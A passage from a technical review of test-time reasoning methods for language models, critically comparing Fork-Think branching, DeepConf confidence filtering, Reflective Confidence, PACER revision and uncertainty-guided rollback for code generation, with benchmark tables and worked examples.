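| GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek 8B | 66.9% / 72.4 | 62.1% / 54.2 | −4.8 |
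| GPQA Diamond, Phi-4 14B | 67.3% / 54.9 | 70.1% / 53.1 | +2.8 |

On average, Fork-Think leaves accuracy practically unchanged (73.9% against 73.5%) and uses about 17% fewer tokens. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so Phi-4's gain on the 2025 exam is the only AIME difference larger than a single problem. The biggest change in the table is the DeepSeek model's drop on GPQA, where it gets nine or ten fewer questions right.

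The shared opening may cause losses like that. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a single trace is read repeatedly, the answers tend to be wrong together because they share their reasoning. Fork-Think's traces share much less, at most 2,048 tokens, but a mistake before the fork still enters all 32 of them, and a vote can't remove it unless enough continuations correct it.

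Running time fell more than token use did. On AIME 2025 it dropped by 38% for Qwen3-8B, 57% for the DeepSeek model and 52% for Phi-4, although Phi-4 generated only 7% fewer tokens. Both methods ran on the same serving software, which can store and reuse a shared opening. Al-Khalili and colleagues do not explain the size of the difference.

### Early stopping and the comparison with DeepConf

The Flex-Fork-Think variant samples continuations one at a time and stops when the leading answer is statistically unlikely to change. The stopping rule comes from adaptive self-consistency (ASC), which applies it to independent traces. Al-Khalili and colleagues compare the variant with ASC and with DeepConf, which abandons traces whose confidence falls too low. Each table cell below gives majority-vote accuracy and the number of tokens in millions.

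| Benchmark and model | ASC | DeepConf | Flex-Fork-Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 80.1% / 10.4 | 81.8% / 11.1 | 81.8% / 7.0 |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek 8B | 86.0% / 10.1 | 89.2% / 16.3 | 86.0% / 9.8 |
| AIME 2024, Phi-4 14B | 77.8% / 6.4 | 80.0% / 8.9 | 77.0% / 6.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 75.4% / 11.6 | 69.0% / 13.8 | 75.6% / 9.1 |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek 8B | 83.3% / 12.0 | 83.3% / 18.9 | 82.4% / 11.6 |
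| AIME 2025, Phi-4 14B | 62.6% / 13.5 | 76.3% / 11.2 | 64.6% / 8.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 61.7% / 58.5 | 62.8% / 64.2 | 63.1% / 35.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek 8B | 67.1% / 42.1 | 67.3% / 73.8 | 62.1% / 34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, Phi-4 14B | 58.1% / 41.8 | 72.7% / 49.3 | 70.7% / 37.8 |

Flex-Fork-Think uses 23% to 53% fewer tokens than DeepConf in every row, but DeepConf is more accurate in all six rows for the DeepSeek model and Phi-4. Al-Khalili and colleagues describe Flex-Fork-Think's accuracy as comparable or slightly lower. That understates the gap for Phi-4 on AIME 2025, which is 11.7 points, or three to four problems. Weighting the votes by confidence narrows the gap only to 9.0 points.

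The comparison may also understate how much DeepConf can save. Fu and colleagues begin each problem with 16 complete warm-up traces. If Al-Khalili and colleagues kept that setting, DeepConf could shorten only the remaining 16 traces in a 32-trace budget.

ASC is the closer comparison, since it differs mainly in starting every trace from scratch. Two of its Phi-4 entries look doubtful. On AIME 2025 it appears to save no tokens, and on GPQA it falls 9 points below the full vote it is meant to approximate. Without the GPQA entry, ASC and Flex-Fork-Think both average about 74% accuracy. Flex-Fork-Think uses 22% to 40% fewer tokens than ASC with Qwen3-8B, but on AIME 2024 it uses only 3% fewer with the DeepSeek model and slightly more with Phi-4.

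### Where the saved tokens come from

Generating the opening once instead of 32 times saves at most 31 × 2,048 tokens per problem, or 1.9 million over an AIME exam. With Qwen3-8B, Fork-Think saved 6.0 million tokens on AIME 2024, so its continuations must also have been shorter than the corresponding parts of independent traces.

A test with shorter openings shows this more clearly. With a 512-token opening, sharing can save at most half a million tokens, yet Qwen3-8B still used 4.2 million fewer than independent sampling, at 81.1% accuracy. The extra saving may arise because a greedy opening leads the model to explore less. The prompts may also contribute, because the model writes the opening under an instruction that omits the request to put the final answer in a box. Sharing alone could explain Phi-4's smaller saving of about one million tokens per exam.

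### Reversing the signal

Al-Khalili and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule matters by replacing it, and the results weaken their explanation of why the method works. On AIME 2024 with the DeepSeek model, branching at the lowest score gave 86.0% accuracy, or 129 correct answers out of 150 over five runs. Branching at the highest score gave the same accuracy, as did branching at the highest entropy (computed over either 10 or 1,000 candidate tokens) and independent sampling with no branching point.

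Only the simplest test for low confidence, branching where the top-token probability was lowest, did worse. It scored 82.6%, about one problem fewer.

This result is useful for anyone who wants to do voting with less compute, since every one of these rules used fewer tokens than independent sampling. But it is not evidence that the signal located a special point in the solution. To show that, the chosen point would have to do better than a random one, or a fixed one such as token 1,000, and Al-Khalili and colleagues ran neither control.

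An appendix extends the test to all three models and both exams, again reporting accuracy and token counts in millions. Its baseline accuracy for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 is 80.7%, compared with 80.1% in the main results.

| Exam and model | Independent | Lowest score | Highest score | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Qwen3-8B | 80.7% / 20.2 | 81.8% / 14.2 | 81.1% / 17.9 | 84.4% / 18.8 |
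| 2024, DeepSeek 8B | 86.0% / 22.6 | 86.0% / 20.1 | 86.0% / 21.1 | 86.0% / 21.1 |
| 2024, Phi-4 14B | 77.8% / 12.2 | 77.3% / 11.4 | 67.8% / 11.5 | 74.4% / 11.6 |
| 2025, Qwen3-8B | 75.4% / 22.1 | 75.6% / 16.0 | 75.7% / 20.8 | 74.4% / 21.5 |
| 2025, DeepSeek 8B | 83.3% / 25.2 | 82.4% / 21.9 | 80.0% / 23.0 | 80.0% / 23.2 |
| 2025, Phi-4 14B | 62.6% / 13.6 | 66.7% / 12.9 | 65.6% / 12.6 | 65.6% / 12.9 |

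Branching at the lowest score gives an average accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 77.5% for the highest entropy and 76.0% for the highest score. But 70% of the gap between the lowest-score and highest-score rules comes from Phi-4 on AIME 2024, where they differ by just under three problems. The lowest-score rule's clearest advantage is that it uses fewer tokens, though the saving is large only with Qwen3-8B.

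The exact position of the fork might matter little because of how tokens are sampled. The sampler in these experiments draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. If the fork falls on a token with a probability above 95%, all 32 continuations start with that token and separate at the next uncertain one, which is usually close by in Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

### The sign of the score

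The published formula is

$$c_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln q_{ij}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i c_i$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the probability of the *j*-th most likely token at position *i*, rescaled so that the top *k* = 10 add up to 1. Al-Khalili and colleagues say that the minimum marks the point where the model is least confident. Read literally, the formula does nearly the reverse. It is the "token confidence" of Fu and colleagues without the minus sign. High values of their measure mean high confidence, so here low values do.

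The score is highest, at −ln 10 (about −2.3), when all ten tokens are equally likely. The distribution with 0.50 on one token and 0.01 on each of fifty others scores −3.7. When one token has a probability of 0.9999 and nine others share the rest, the score is −10.3, so choosing the minimum score would select the near-certain token.

The exception is a position where two tokens have probabilities near 0.50 and eight others have 0.000001, which scores even lower, at −11.2. A choice between a plus and a minus sign could therefore be selected, and that might be a fork worth exploring. But more than half of Qwen3-8B's tokens are close to certain, so most of the selected positions probably are too.

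With *k* = 1 and no rescaling, the formula works as intended because its minimum is at the position with the lowest top-token probability. The mistake may have arisen when *k* was increased to 10.

The error may also be only in the write-up. Al-Khalili and colleagues link to a code repository, and if that code includes the minus sign, the experiments did branch at uncertain positions. The equation, the pseudocode and the appendix all take the minimum of the average log-probability, while the prose describes low confidence. Readers can't tell from the paper alone which version produced the results.

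The token counts favour the literal reading. In five of the six rows above, the highest-score rule is closer than the lowest-score rule to the entropy rule in token use. The highest-score and entropy rules also have identical accuracy in three rows. If the lowest score marked uncertain positions, the lowest-score rule should be the one that behaves like the entropy rule. If the literal reading is right, the small advantage of the lowest-score rule comes from branching where the model was confident.

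### What the chosen positions look like

The ten most common branching tokens on AIME were mathematical notation: the letters a and b, an opening bracket with x, the equals, plus and minus signs, and the digits 1, 2, 4 and 5. This also fits the literal reading, since Wang, Yu and colleagues found that pieces of formulas were among the lowest-entropy tokens.

Al-Khalili and colleagues in effect reply, correctly, that a sign or a digit can decide whether a solution is right. They cite the pivotal tokens of the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, but that report's definition doesn't include low confidence. Notation also isn't always predictable. Brackets and LaTeX commands are among the high-entropy tokens that Cao and colleagues exclude from branching. The token types are therefore only suggestive.

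On AIME 2024, 83% of the branching points fell within or right after a key reasoning step, often in the middle of an equation. Al-Khalili and colleagues take this as a sign that the points are important. They don't report what share of all tokens falls in such places, and it could be high in a mathematical solution.

They also divided the opening into five equal ranges of about 410 tokens each and compared accuracy by where the fork occurred. Forks in the first two ranges often did worse. On AIME 2025, forks from the second range onward did much better than independent sampling. On AIME 2024, the best ranges were the third and fifth for Qwen3-8B and the third and fourth for the DeepSeek model. They conclude that branching later can produce better traces.

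But each problem has only one branching point, so different position ranges contain different problems. An exam has 30 problems, or six per range on average, and two or three easy ones can raise a range's score well above the baseline, which covers the whole exam. Repeating the runs doesn't help much, because greedy decoding should produce the same opening, and therefore the same branching point, every time. A fair test would branch the same problem at several positions.

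### Tests that vary only the position

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, ran a test of this kind. They generated one solution to each MATH-500 problem and looked for places where entropy had just risen:

$$\Delta_t = \max(0,\; H_t - H_{t-1})$$

They use the rise in entropy because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, and the first of those tokens is the most useful place to restart. In each solution they chose five positions from the top tenth of $\Delta_t$ and five from the bottom tenth, then resampled the rest of the solution 16 times from each position. The number of different final answers, divided by 16, averaged 0.63 after large rises and 0.47 after small ones. Position clearly matters, but even positions with small rises led to many different answers, which helps explain how opposite rules could do equally well in Fork-Think.

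More varied answers aren't necessarily more accurate, so Zhou and colleagues tested accuracy separately. Their full method repeatedly cuts a trace, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text to which the model assigns high probability. With the same number of rewrites, cutting at entropy rises gave higher accuracy than cutting at uniformly random positions in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 points on average. The largest gain was 5.9 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, and several gains were close to zero.

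*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a somewhat larger effect in training. Choosing forks at random during training led to an average mathematics score of 40.1, and choosing them by entropy, from the same eligible positions and with the same budget, raised it to 43.2.

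## DeepConf and Reflective Confidence: stopping or correcting a weak solution

DeepConf, by Fu and colleagues, samples many independent traces, abandons those whose confidence drops too far, and takes a weighted vote among the rest. Branching methods, by contrast, generate more text when confidence falls. A later method, Reflective Confidence, responds to the same drop by prompting the model to find and fix its mistake.

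### How DeepConf stops a trace

At each token, the software computes the "token confidence" $C_i$, the negated average log-probability of the 20 most likely tokens. It averages this over the last 2,048 tokens, and the lowest average anywhere in the trace becomes the trace's score:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{2048}\sum_{i=t-2047}^{t} C_i, \qquad S = \min_t G_t$$

For every question, the model first writes 16 complete traces as a warm-up, and their scores set a threshold. DeepConf-low sets it so that only the most confident 10% of the warm-up traces pass, and DeepConf-high so that 90% pass. From then on, the software ends any trace as soon as its window average falls below the threshold. Each surviving trace votes with a weight equal to its score. Sampling stops after 512 traces, or earlier if the leading answer $\hat a$ holds at least 95% of the total weight:

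$$\beta = \frac{V(\hat a)}{\sum_a V(a)} \ge 0.95$$

Suppose the 16 warm-up traces for one question score 9.8, 10.4, 10.9, 11.3, 11.6, 12.0, 12.2, 12.5, 12.9, 13.1, 13.4, 13.8, 14.1, 14.6, 15.2 and 15.9. DeepConf-low keeps the top two, so its threshold is 15.2, while DeepConf-high keeps the top 14, so its threshold is 10.9. The window average of the next trace starts at 16.8 and first drops below 15.2 at token 7,300, when it reaches 15.1. DeepConf-low ends the trace there, which saves 12,700 tokens if it would have run to 20,000, but DeepConf-high lets it continue.

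Suppose the two warm-up traces that DeepConf-low kept disagree. The one scoring 15.9 answers 60, and the one scoring 15.2 answers 72. Sampling continues because 60 holds only 51% of the weight, and it needs 95% to stop. If every later trace that passes the threshold scores 16 and answers 60, 18 more passing traces are needed. Only about one trace in eight or nine passes, so this would take roughly 150 attempts. If both warm-up traces had answered 60, the pseudocode would have stopped right after the warm-up with only two votes.

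### Filtering complete traces

Fu and colleagues generated and stored 4,096 complete traces per problem. In the offline experiments, each run draws 512 of these, keeps the most confident fraction, and takes a vote on their answers. Averaging over 64 runs removes most of the sampling noise, but each contest still has only 30 problems.

In this setting, GPT-OSS-120B reached 99.9% on AIME 2025, a gain of slightly less than one problem over a plain vote. The filter kept the 10% of traces with the highest average confidence over their last 2,048 tokens.

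The table gives accuracy in percent. "Weighted" means all 512 traces vote, each weighted by its average confidence. The last three columns show results for only the top tenth of traces, ranked by a different score in each column.

| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Weighted | Lowest window | Last 2,048 tokens | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
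| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 88.9 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 77.9 | 75.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 93.2 |
| Average of 23 combinations | 83.0 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 83.9 |

Weighting votes by confidence has almost no effect on accuracy by itself. A trace that scores 16 counts only 7% more than one that scores 15, which rarely changes the winning answer. The improvement comes from discarding the least confident 90% of traces, and it averages about 1.5 percentage points.

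Fu and colleagues don't compare this with keeping a random tenth of the traces, but one of their variants is close to that comparison. Ranking traces by confidence over the first tenth of their text gives 81.9%, a point below the plain vote, so confidence near the end of a trace carries information about the answer. This is a problem for early stopping, because the software has to act before the most informative part of the trace is written. The score behind the 99.9% result can't be used to stop a trace early.

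### When the most confident traces are wrong

Keeping only the most confident tenth of traces lowers GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT 2025. Accuracy falls from 92.9% to 90.5% when confidence is measured over the least confident tenth of each trace's windows, and to 88.9% when it is measured over the end of each trace. When it is measured over the whole trace, accuracy falls to 80.3%, a loss of almost four problems.

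A small group of confident wrong traces is enough to make the filtered vote fail. Suppose 358 of 512 traces reach the right answer and 154 reach the same wrong one. A plain majority vote picks the right answer. But if the filter keeps only the 51 most confident traces, and 31 of those are wrong, the wrong answer wins 31 to 20. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, since all 51 scores are high. Larger pools make this failure more consistent, because sampling noise is less likely to tip the vote to the right answer.

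In the preprint, keeping only the top 10% of traces by lowest-window score beat the plain vote in 12 of 20 combinations of model and contest, by 0.3 to 9.4 points, and lost in the other eight, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to rare cases in which confidence concentrates on a wrong answer. Where stability matters, they recommend keeping 90% of traces, which is safe but gains only about 0.2 points.

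Part of the trouble may be that the score can penalize a model for checking its work. Fu and colleagues regard repeated low-confidence words such as "wait" and "think again" as signs that the reasoning is breaking down, but a model can also produce them when it is checking a step. A trace that catches its own mistake could then score lower than one that makes a familiar mistake fluently.

### Where the token savings come from

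The online version of DeepConf ends weak traces during generation. Fu and colleagues simulate this with the stored traces, counting tokens only up to the point where DeepConf would have stopped each one. Each table cell gives accuracy and the number of tokens in millions.

| Model and benchmark | Plain vote of 512 | DeepConf-high | DeepConf-low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% / 323 | 97.0% / 142 | 97.9% / 49 |
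| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% / 409 | 93.0% / 278 | 92.0% / 97 |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% / 449 | 70.0% / 343 | 77.6% / 160 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% / 277 | 82.8% / 199 | 78.1% / 131 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% / 243 | 80.2% / 161 | 80.2% / 114 |

DeepConf reached 99.9% accuracy in an experiment that generated 512 complete traces and saved no tokens. The abstract also reports a token saving of up to 84.7%, but that comes from a different experiment, where accuracy was 97.9%.

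Over all 23 combinations, DeepConf-low averages 84.2%, compared with 82.8% for the plain vote, and saves between 44% and 85% of the tokens. The accuracy gain comes entirely from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, while the average for the two GPT-OSS models doesn't change.

Much of the saving has nothing to do with token probabilities. In a test with Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the plain vote used 200 million tokens. Ending weak traces under the DeepConf-high threshold reduced this only to 194 million, and stopping on consensus then brought it down to 88 million. With DeepConf-low, ending weak traces reduced it to 140 million and consensus to 66 million. A plain vote can stop on consensus too, as adaptive self-consistency does, and that would have been the fairer baseline. (It is also the baseline against which the later rerun by Al-Khalili and colleagues gives DeepConf a mixed record.)

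DeepConf-low's 85% saving is also less impressive than it looks, because the 512-trace vote it is compared with had levelled off long before it reached 512 traces. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) measured how many tokens a plain vote needs before more traces stop helping. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the vote reached 99% of its eventual gain after 189,000 tokens per problem. Fu and colleagues' plain vote used about 10.8 million, and DeepConf-low used 1.6 million. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the two set-ups differ (single traces were right only 79% of the time in the 2026 paper).

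### Right and wrong traces on the same problem

To support their signal, Fu and colleagues plot traces from all 30 HMMT problems together and show that right traces have higher confidence than wrong ones. Such a plot can mislead because it mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose every trace scores 17 on an easy problem, where 90% are right, and 13 on a hard one, where 10% are right. Across both problems, a random right trace scores higher than a random wrong one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. But the score can't distinguish right traces from wrong ones within either problem, and a vote only compares traces from the same problem.

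Iwase and colleagues therefore measured how well confidence separates right traces from wrong ones within each problem, for five models on four benchmarks. Their measure is the probability that a right trace scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Across the 20 combinations, this probability averages 0.57 for confidence over the end of the trace and 0.49 for confidence over the lowest tenth of windows, the score most similar to the one DeepConf uses for stopping. With Ministral3-14B, it falls between 0.33 and 0.42 for both scores on every benchmark, so the wrong trace usually scores higher than the right one.

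Their alternative uses no token probabilities. It cuts each trace three quarters of the way through, has the model rewrite the rest, and gives more weight to answers that reappear. This method averages 0.69. On HMMT 2026 with GPT-OSS-120B, a vote weighted by end-of-trace confidence needed 72% as many tokens as a plain vote to get 90% of the benefit of voting. Adaptive self-consistency needed 63%, and the rewriting method needed 46%, including the rewritten text.

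DeepConf had small effects in two other tests. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), DeepConf-style scores barely changed the results of a vote among 128 traces, except that the top-tenth filter, which kept about 13 traces, did worse. The paper reasonably attributes this to the smaller pool. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark for agents that operate websites, the best DeepConf variant had a success rate of 43.8% and majority voting had 43.2%.

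### Reflective Confidence: repairing the trace instead

A trace that DeepConf abandons may need only a small correction. *Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) keeps the windowed average and sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of the warm-up scores, much as DeepConf-high does. When a trace's average falls below the threshold, the software pauses generation and prompts the model with the original problem, the partial trace, and an instruction to criticize and correct the reasoning. It then appends the correction to the partial trace and lets the model continue from there. The faulty passage stays in the model's input, whereas a rollback would delete it.

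Zeng and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on one exam, AIME 2025. Half of the traces in each budget are warm-up traces, which never receive a reflection. They also tried a variant that uses the same trigger but deletes the last sentence and has the model continue from there.

| Method | Two traces: accuracy / million tokens | 32 traces: accuracy / million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.3% / 0.87 | 70.0% / 16.7 |
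| DeepConf | 70.0% / 0.86 | 73.3% / 15.6 |
| Rewriting the last sentence | not tested | 76.7% / 16.5 |
| Reflective Confidence | 80.0% / 0.89 | 83.3% / 18.0 |

With 32 traces, reflection solves three more problems than DeepConf and uses 15% more tokens. Every accuracy corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, so these are probably single runs, in which a difference of two or three problems can easily be luck. The baseline is also lower than the 75.4% that Al-Khalili and colleagues got from the same 32-trace vote, averaged over five runs.

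The size of the gain is hard to explain by the rule that triggers reflection. If the threshold is the second-lowest of 16 warm-up scores, a new trace falls below it about 12% of the time, or about two of the 16 remaining traces per problem. Changing two votes out of 32 would decide the outcome only when the vote was very close, yet accuracy with reflection was four problems higher than with the plain vote. The rule also implies about 56 reflections over the whole exam, which would account for the extra 1.3 million tokens only if each used about 23,000, more than an average complete trace. Perhaps the software intervened more often than the description implies, or the token count includes text that the model reread.

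As in Fork-Think, the printed formula for token confidence lacks a minus sign. Taken literally, the formula would interrupt the model at its most certain points. The paper's worked example suggests that the code used the correct formula, because the trigger fires in the middle of a passage where the model repeatedly writes "wait".

That example concerns a 5 × 5 grid of white and black chips, in which each row and column may hold only one colour and no further chip can be added. The model had been going in circles about whether some rows could be empty. After the prompt, it concluded that every row and column must have a colour, and proposed to count all the ways of choosing them. Zeng and colleagues present this as the correction of a fundamental misunderstanding. But there are 1,024 such choices, and 122 of them leave some row or column empty, so the right count is 902. The reflection ended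 the dithering, and in doing so brushed aside the very cases the model had been worrying about. (The quoted text breaks off before the final answer, so the model may have noticed later.)

### Was it the moment or the reflection?

Zeng and colleagues report that 65.8% of the traces that received a reflection reached the right answer. They give no figure for the same traces without reflection. According to Fu and colleagues, 68% of Qwen3-8B's single traces on this exam are correct, so 65.8% would be ordinary for an average trace.

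The variant that rewrites the last sentence is more informative. Only 35.4% of its interrupted traces ended correctly. If rewriting one sentence changes little, then the trigger did find traces that were likely to fail, and reflection nearly doubled their chance of success. This is the paper's best evidence for both the trigger and the reflection. It doesn't show that the drop in confidence was the right moment to intervene. That would require the same prompt to do worse at a random point in the same traces, or at the end of them. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this, since they varied the intervention and kept the trigger fixed.

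*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) compares different triggers for the same rollback procedure, though on image captions rather than reasoning. When confidence alone triggered rollback, captions mentioned more objects that weren't in the picture than they did without rollback. Triggers that drew on how the model had used the image reduced these errors. The paper explains that every false alarm deletes a correct passage, which the model may replace with something worse. Reflection deletes nothing, but a model told to find a mistake can still abandon a correct solution.

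### A single revision for every surviving trace

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, present PACER, which revises answers without waiting for a trigger. PACER first runs a version of DeepConf with 256 traces, 64 of them as a warm-up. Typically 20 to 25 traces survive, in addition to the warm-up traces that pass. The software then writes a short summary of the leading answers, with the support for each and an excerpt from its highest-scoring trace. It sends every surviving trace back to the model once with this summary, and the model either keeps or changes that trace's answer. A weighted vote over the revised answers then picks the final one.

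They give a simple condition for when this pays. Let *p* be the share of traces that are right before revision, α the share of wrong ones that revision repairs, and β the share of right ones that it damages. Afterwards the share is

$$p' = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

which exceeds *p* only when *p* is below α/(α + β). If revision repairs 20% of wrong traces and damages 10% of right ones, it raises accuracy from 60% to 62%, but lowers it from 80% to 76%. This is the case for having a gate at all, since a good one would send only doubtful traces for revision. PACER revises the traces that DeepConf judged most confident. Zhang and colleagues want to reach confident errors this way, which no low-confidence trigger would catch, but they don't report how often revision repaired or damaged an answer.

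The results are the number of problems solved out of 30. BRUMO is a mathematics contest at Brown University.

| Model and contest | Vote of 256 | DeepConf version | PACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, AIME 2025 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek, BRUMO 2025 | 28 | 28 | 29 |
| DeepSeek, HMMT 2025 | 21 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 27 | 27 | 29 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BRUMO 2025 | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 25 | 25 | 28 |

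Over the six rows, PACER solves eight more problems than the DeepConf version and does no worse on any of them. But five of the eight come from GPT-OSS-120B on AIME and HMMT, where the baselines look weak. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a plain vote with that model solved an average of 29.1 and 27.8 problems on the same two contests, about as many as PACER solves here. The printed formulas can't have produced these results, because they label Fu and colleagues' confidence measure "uncertainty" and give every vote a negative weight, so the most popular answer would tend to lose.

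Zhang and colleagues also compared PACER with plain self-refinement, in which the model rechecks its solution without seeing any rival answers. PACER's summary of rival answers reduced the tokens spent on revision by 17% to 28% "while maintaining accuracy". They give no accuracy figures for this test, but the wording implies that self-refinement was about as accurate. If so, the benefit came mostly from revising, and the rival answers only made the revision shorter.

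## Uncertainty-guided rollback in code generation

Revising a solution can make it worse when there is no reliable evidence that it was wrong, but programs can be run to check for errors. The study by Wu and colleagues is the most direct test so far of what token probabilities add to backtracking. Their method rolls back only after a check fails, and uses token probabilities only to help decide how far back to go. Entropy-Gated Branching, by contrast, deletes text at an entropy spike without any sign of an error.

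Two results support using tests, rather than token probabilities, to decide whether a program is wrong. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares right and wrong programs by the least confident tenth of their tokens. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that call many software libraries, CodeLlama and QwenCoder were more confident at those tokens in their wrong programs than in their right ones. *ROCODE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the rollback system on which Wu and colleagues build, solves 57.3% of HumanEval with CodeLlama-7B. That figure fell to 45.1% when the system used the highest-entropy token, instead of the compiler and tests, as the sign of an error.

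### One program through the loop

The loop of Wu and colleagues works as follows:

1. The model writes one line.
2. The software patches the unfinished program so that it can run, checks its syntax, looks for repeated code and runs the public tests, which are the examples supplied with the task.
3. If the program passes, the line stays and the model writes the next one.
4. If it fails, the software deletes everything from the reported error onwards, and the model writes again from there.
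5. If the failure has no usable location, or the same location has failed more than twice in a row, the software goes back to the start of the most uncertain line instead.
6. After each rollback, the software multiplies the weight of the token that began the deleted text by 0.9, which makes a repeat less likely.

The loop ends when the program is complete or the model has written 1,536 tokens, including deleted ones. The program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

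Suppose the task is to compute how many hours pass before two approaching trains meet, and the model begins like this:

```python
speed = v1 - v2
hours = distance / closing_speed
```

The second line fails because no variable called `closing_speed` exists. Python reports the line, the software deletes it, and the model writes `hours = distance / speed` and then `return hours`. On a public test with a distance of 300 and speeds of 60 and 90, the program returns −10 instead of the expected 2 hours. The program didn't crash, so Python reports no line number, and the software instead compares the lines by their highest token entropy. The first line ranks highest at 0.78 nats because the model split most of its probability between minus and plus. The software deletes that line and the two after it.

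At a temperature of 0.2, which Wu and colleagues use in their equal-budget test, the model now has about a 45% chance of writing plus. If it writes minus again, the same test fails and the next rollback will probably target the same line. After two attempts, the chance that the model has found the right operator is about 70%.

The penalty barely helps in this case. It falls on the first token of the deleted text, `speed`, and leaves the minus sign alone. Jiang, Dong and colleagues penalise the whole failed path instead, multiplying the probability of the old token at position *t* by

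$$\lambda^{\,t-r}, \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

where *r* is the rollback point. A minus sign four tokens after that point would have its probability multiplied by 0.66, enough to make plus the favourite after a single failure.

### Eight signals in the same loop

Wu and colleagues ran the loop with eight uncertainty signals on seven models, six with about 7 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the seven models. MBPP is another set of short Python tasks, HumanEval-CPP is a C++ version of HumanEval, and APPS contains competition problems.

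| Signal | Summary over a line | HumanEval | MBPP | HumanEval-CPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Maximum | 46.9 | 31.1 | 38.1 | 14.0 |
| Negative log-likelihood | Mean | 46.0 | 30.3 | 35.0 | 12.9 |
| Margin | Mean | 45.6 | 30.1 | 35.9 | 13.3 |
| Gini impurity | Mean | 45.4 | 30.0 | 35.7 | 13.1 |
| Top-token probability | Maximum of 1 − p₁ | 44.0 | 29.4 | 34.6 | 12.1 |
| Top-token probability | Mean of 1 − p₁ | 43.6 | 28.6 | 34.4 | 11.6 |
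| Predictive entropy | Mean, five passes | 43.6 | 28.7 | 33.0 | 11.6 |
| Variation ratio | Mean, five passes | 42.0 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 9.4 |

Token entropy has the best average on all four benchmarks, but no signal is best in every case. On HumanEval, entropy is best or tied for best with three models, as is the margin with three others and Gini impurity with two. Most of the gaps are small, and every figure comes from a single run. The two signals that need five passes rank last or close to last, so their extra computation does not improve results here.

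The two rows for top-token probability use the same formula, but one summarises a line by its mean and the other by its maximum. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) proposes averaging only the highest entropies in a program, so that routine tokens don't dilute the decisive ones. In this comparison, the maximum beats the mean on every benchmark, though by less than one point. A line is much shorter than a program, so it has fewer routine tokens to dilute the decisive ones.

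Entropy is a mediocre signal for CodeLlama-7B, the model used in the more detailed experiments below. Rollback guided by entropy solves 39% of HumanEval problems, compared with 44% for rollback guided by the margin. The weakest signal still gives 36%, three points more than rollback with no signal. Even a poor signal helps, so perhaps part of the benefit comes from going back to a different line, whichever line it is.

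### What the signal adds on an equal budget

In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues compare the full method with restarting from scratch after each failure, with a limit of 1,536 tokens for each. Averaged over the seven models, the full method solves 47% of HumanEval and restarting solves 30%. But these runs use a temperature of 0, at which a model given the same prompt should write the same program again, so restarting is little more than a single attempt. With CodeLlama-7B, restarting scores 23%, the same as plain decoding.

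A separate experiment with CodeLlama-7B uses a temperature of 0.2, which allows some variety. CodeForces2305 is a set of 90 competition problems.

| Strategy | HumanEval: solved | Tokens | Rollbacks | CodeForces2305: solved | Tokens | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from scratch | 23.17% | 1,224 | – | 2.22% | 1,427 | – |
| Return to the error line | 32.32% | 935 | 72 | 2.22% | 1,399 | 97 |
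| Full method | 41.46% | 644 | 13 | 4.44% | 1,305 | 51 |

On HumanEval, the full method solves 15 more tasks than error-line rollback and uses about a third fewer tokens. On CodeForces2305, it solves four problems and the other strategies solve two each, but these counts are too small to support any conclusion.

The rollback counts help explain the result. Error-line rollback goes back 72 times per HumanEval task and writes only 13 tokens each time, roughly one line. It seems to get stuck, deleting and rewriting the same place until the budget runs out. The full method leaves that place after two failures. Any rule that went further back would also get it unstuck, even one that picked an earlier line at random.

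The component test supports the same conclusion. Jiang, Dong and colleagues had already run a similar test with the same model and benchmark, and they report averages over three trials.

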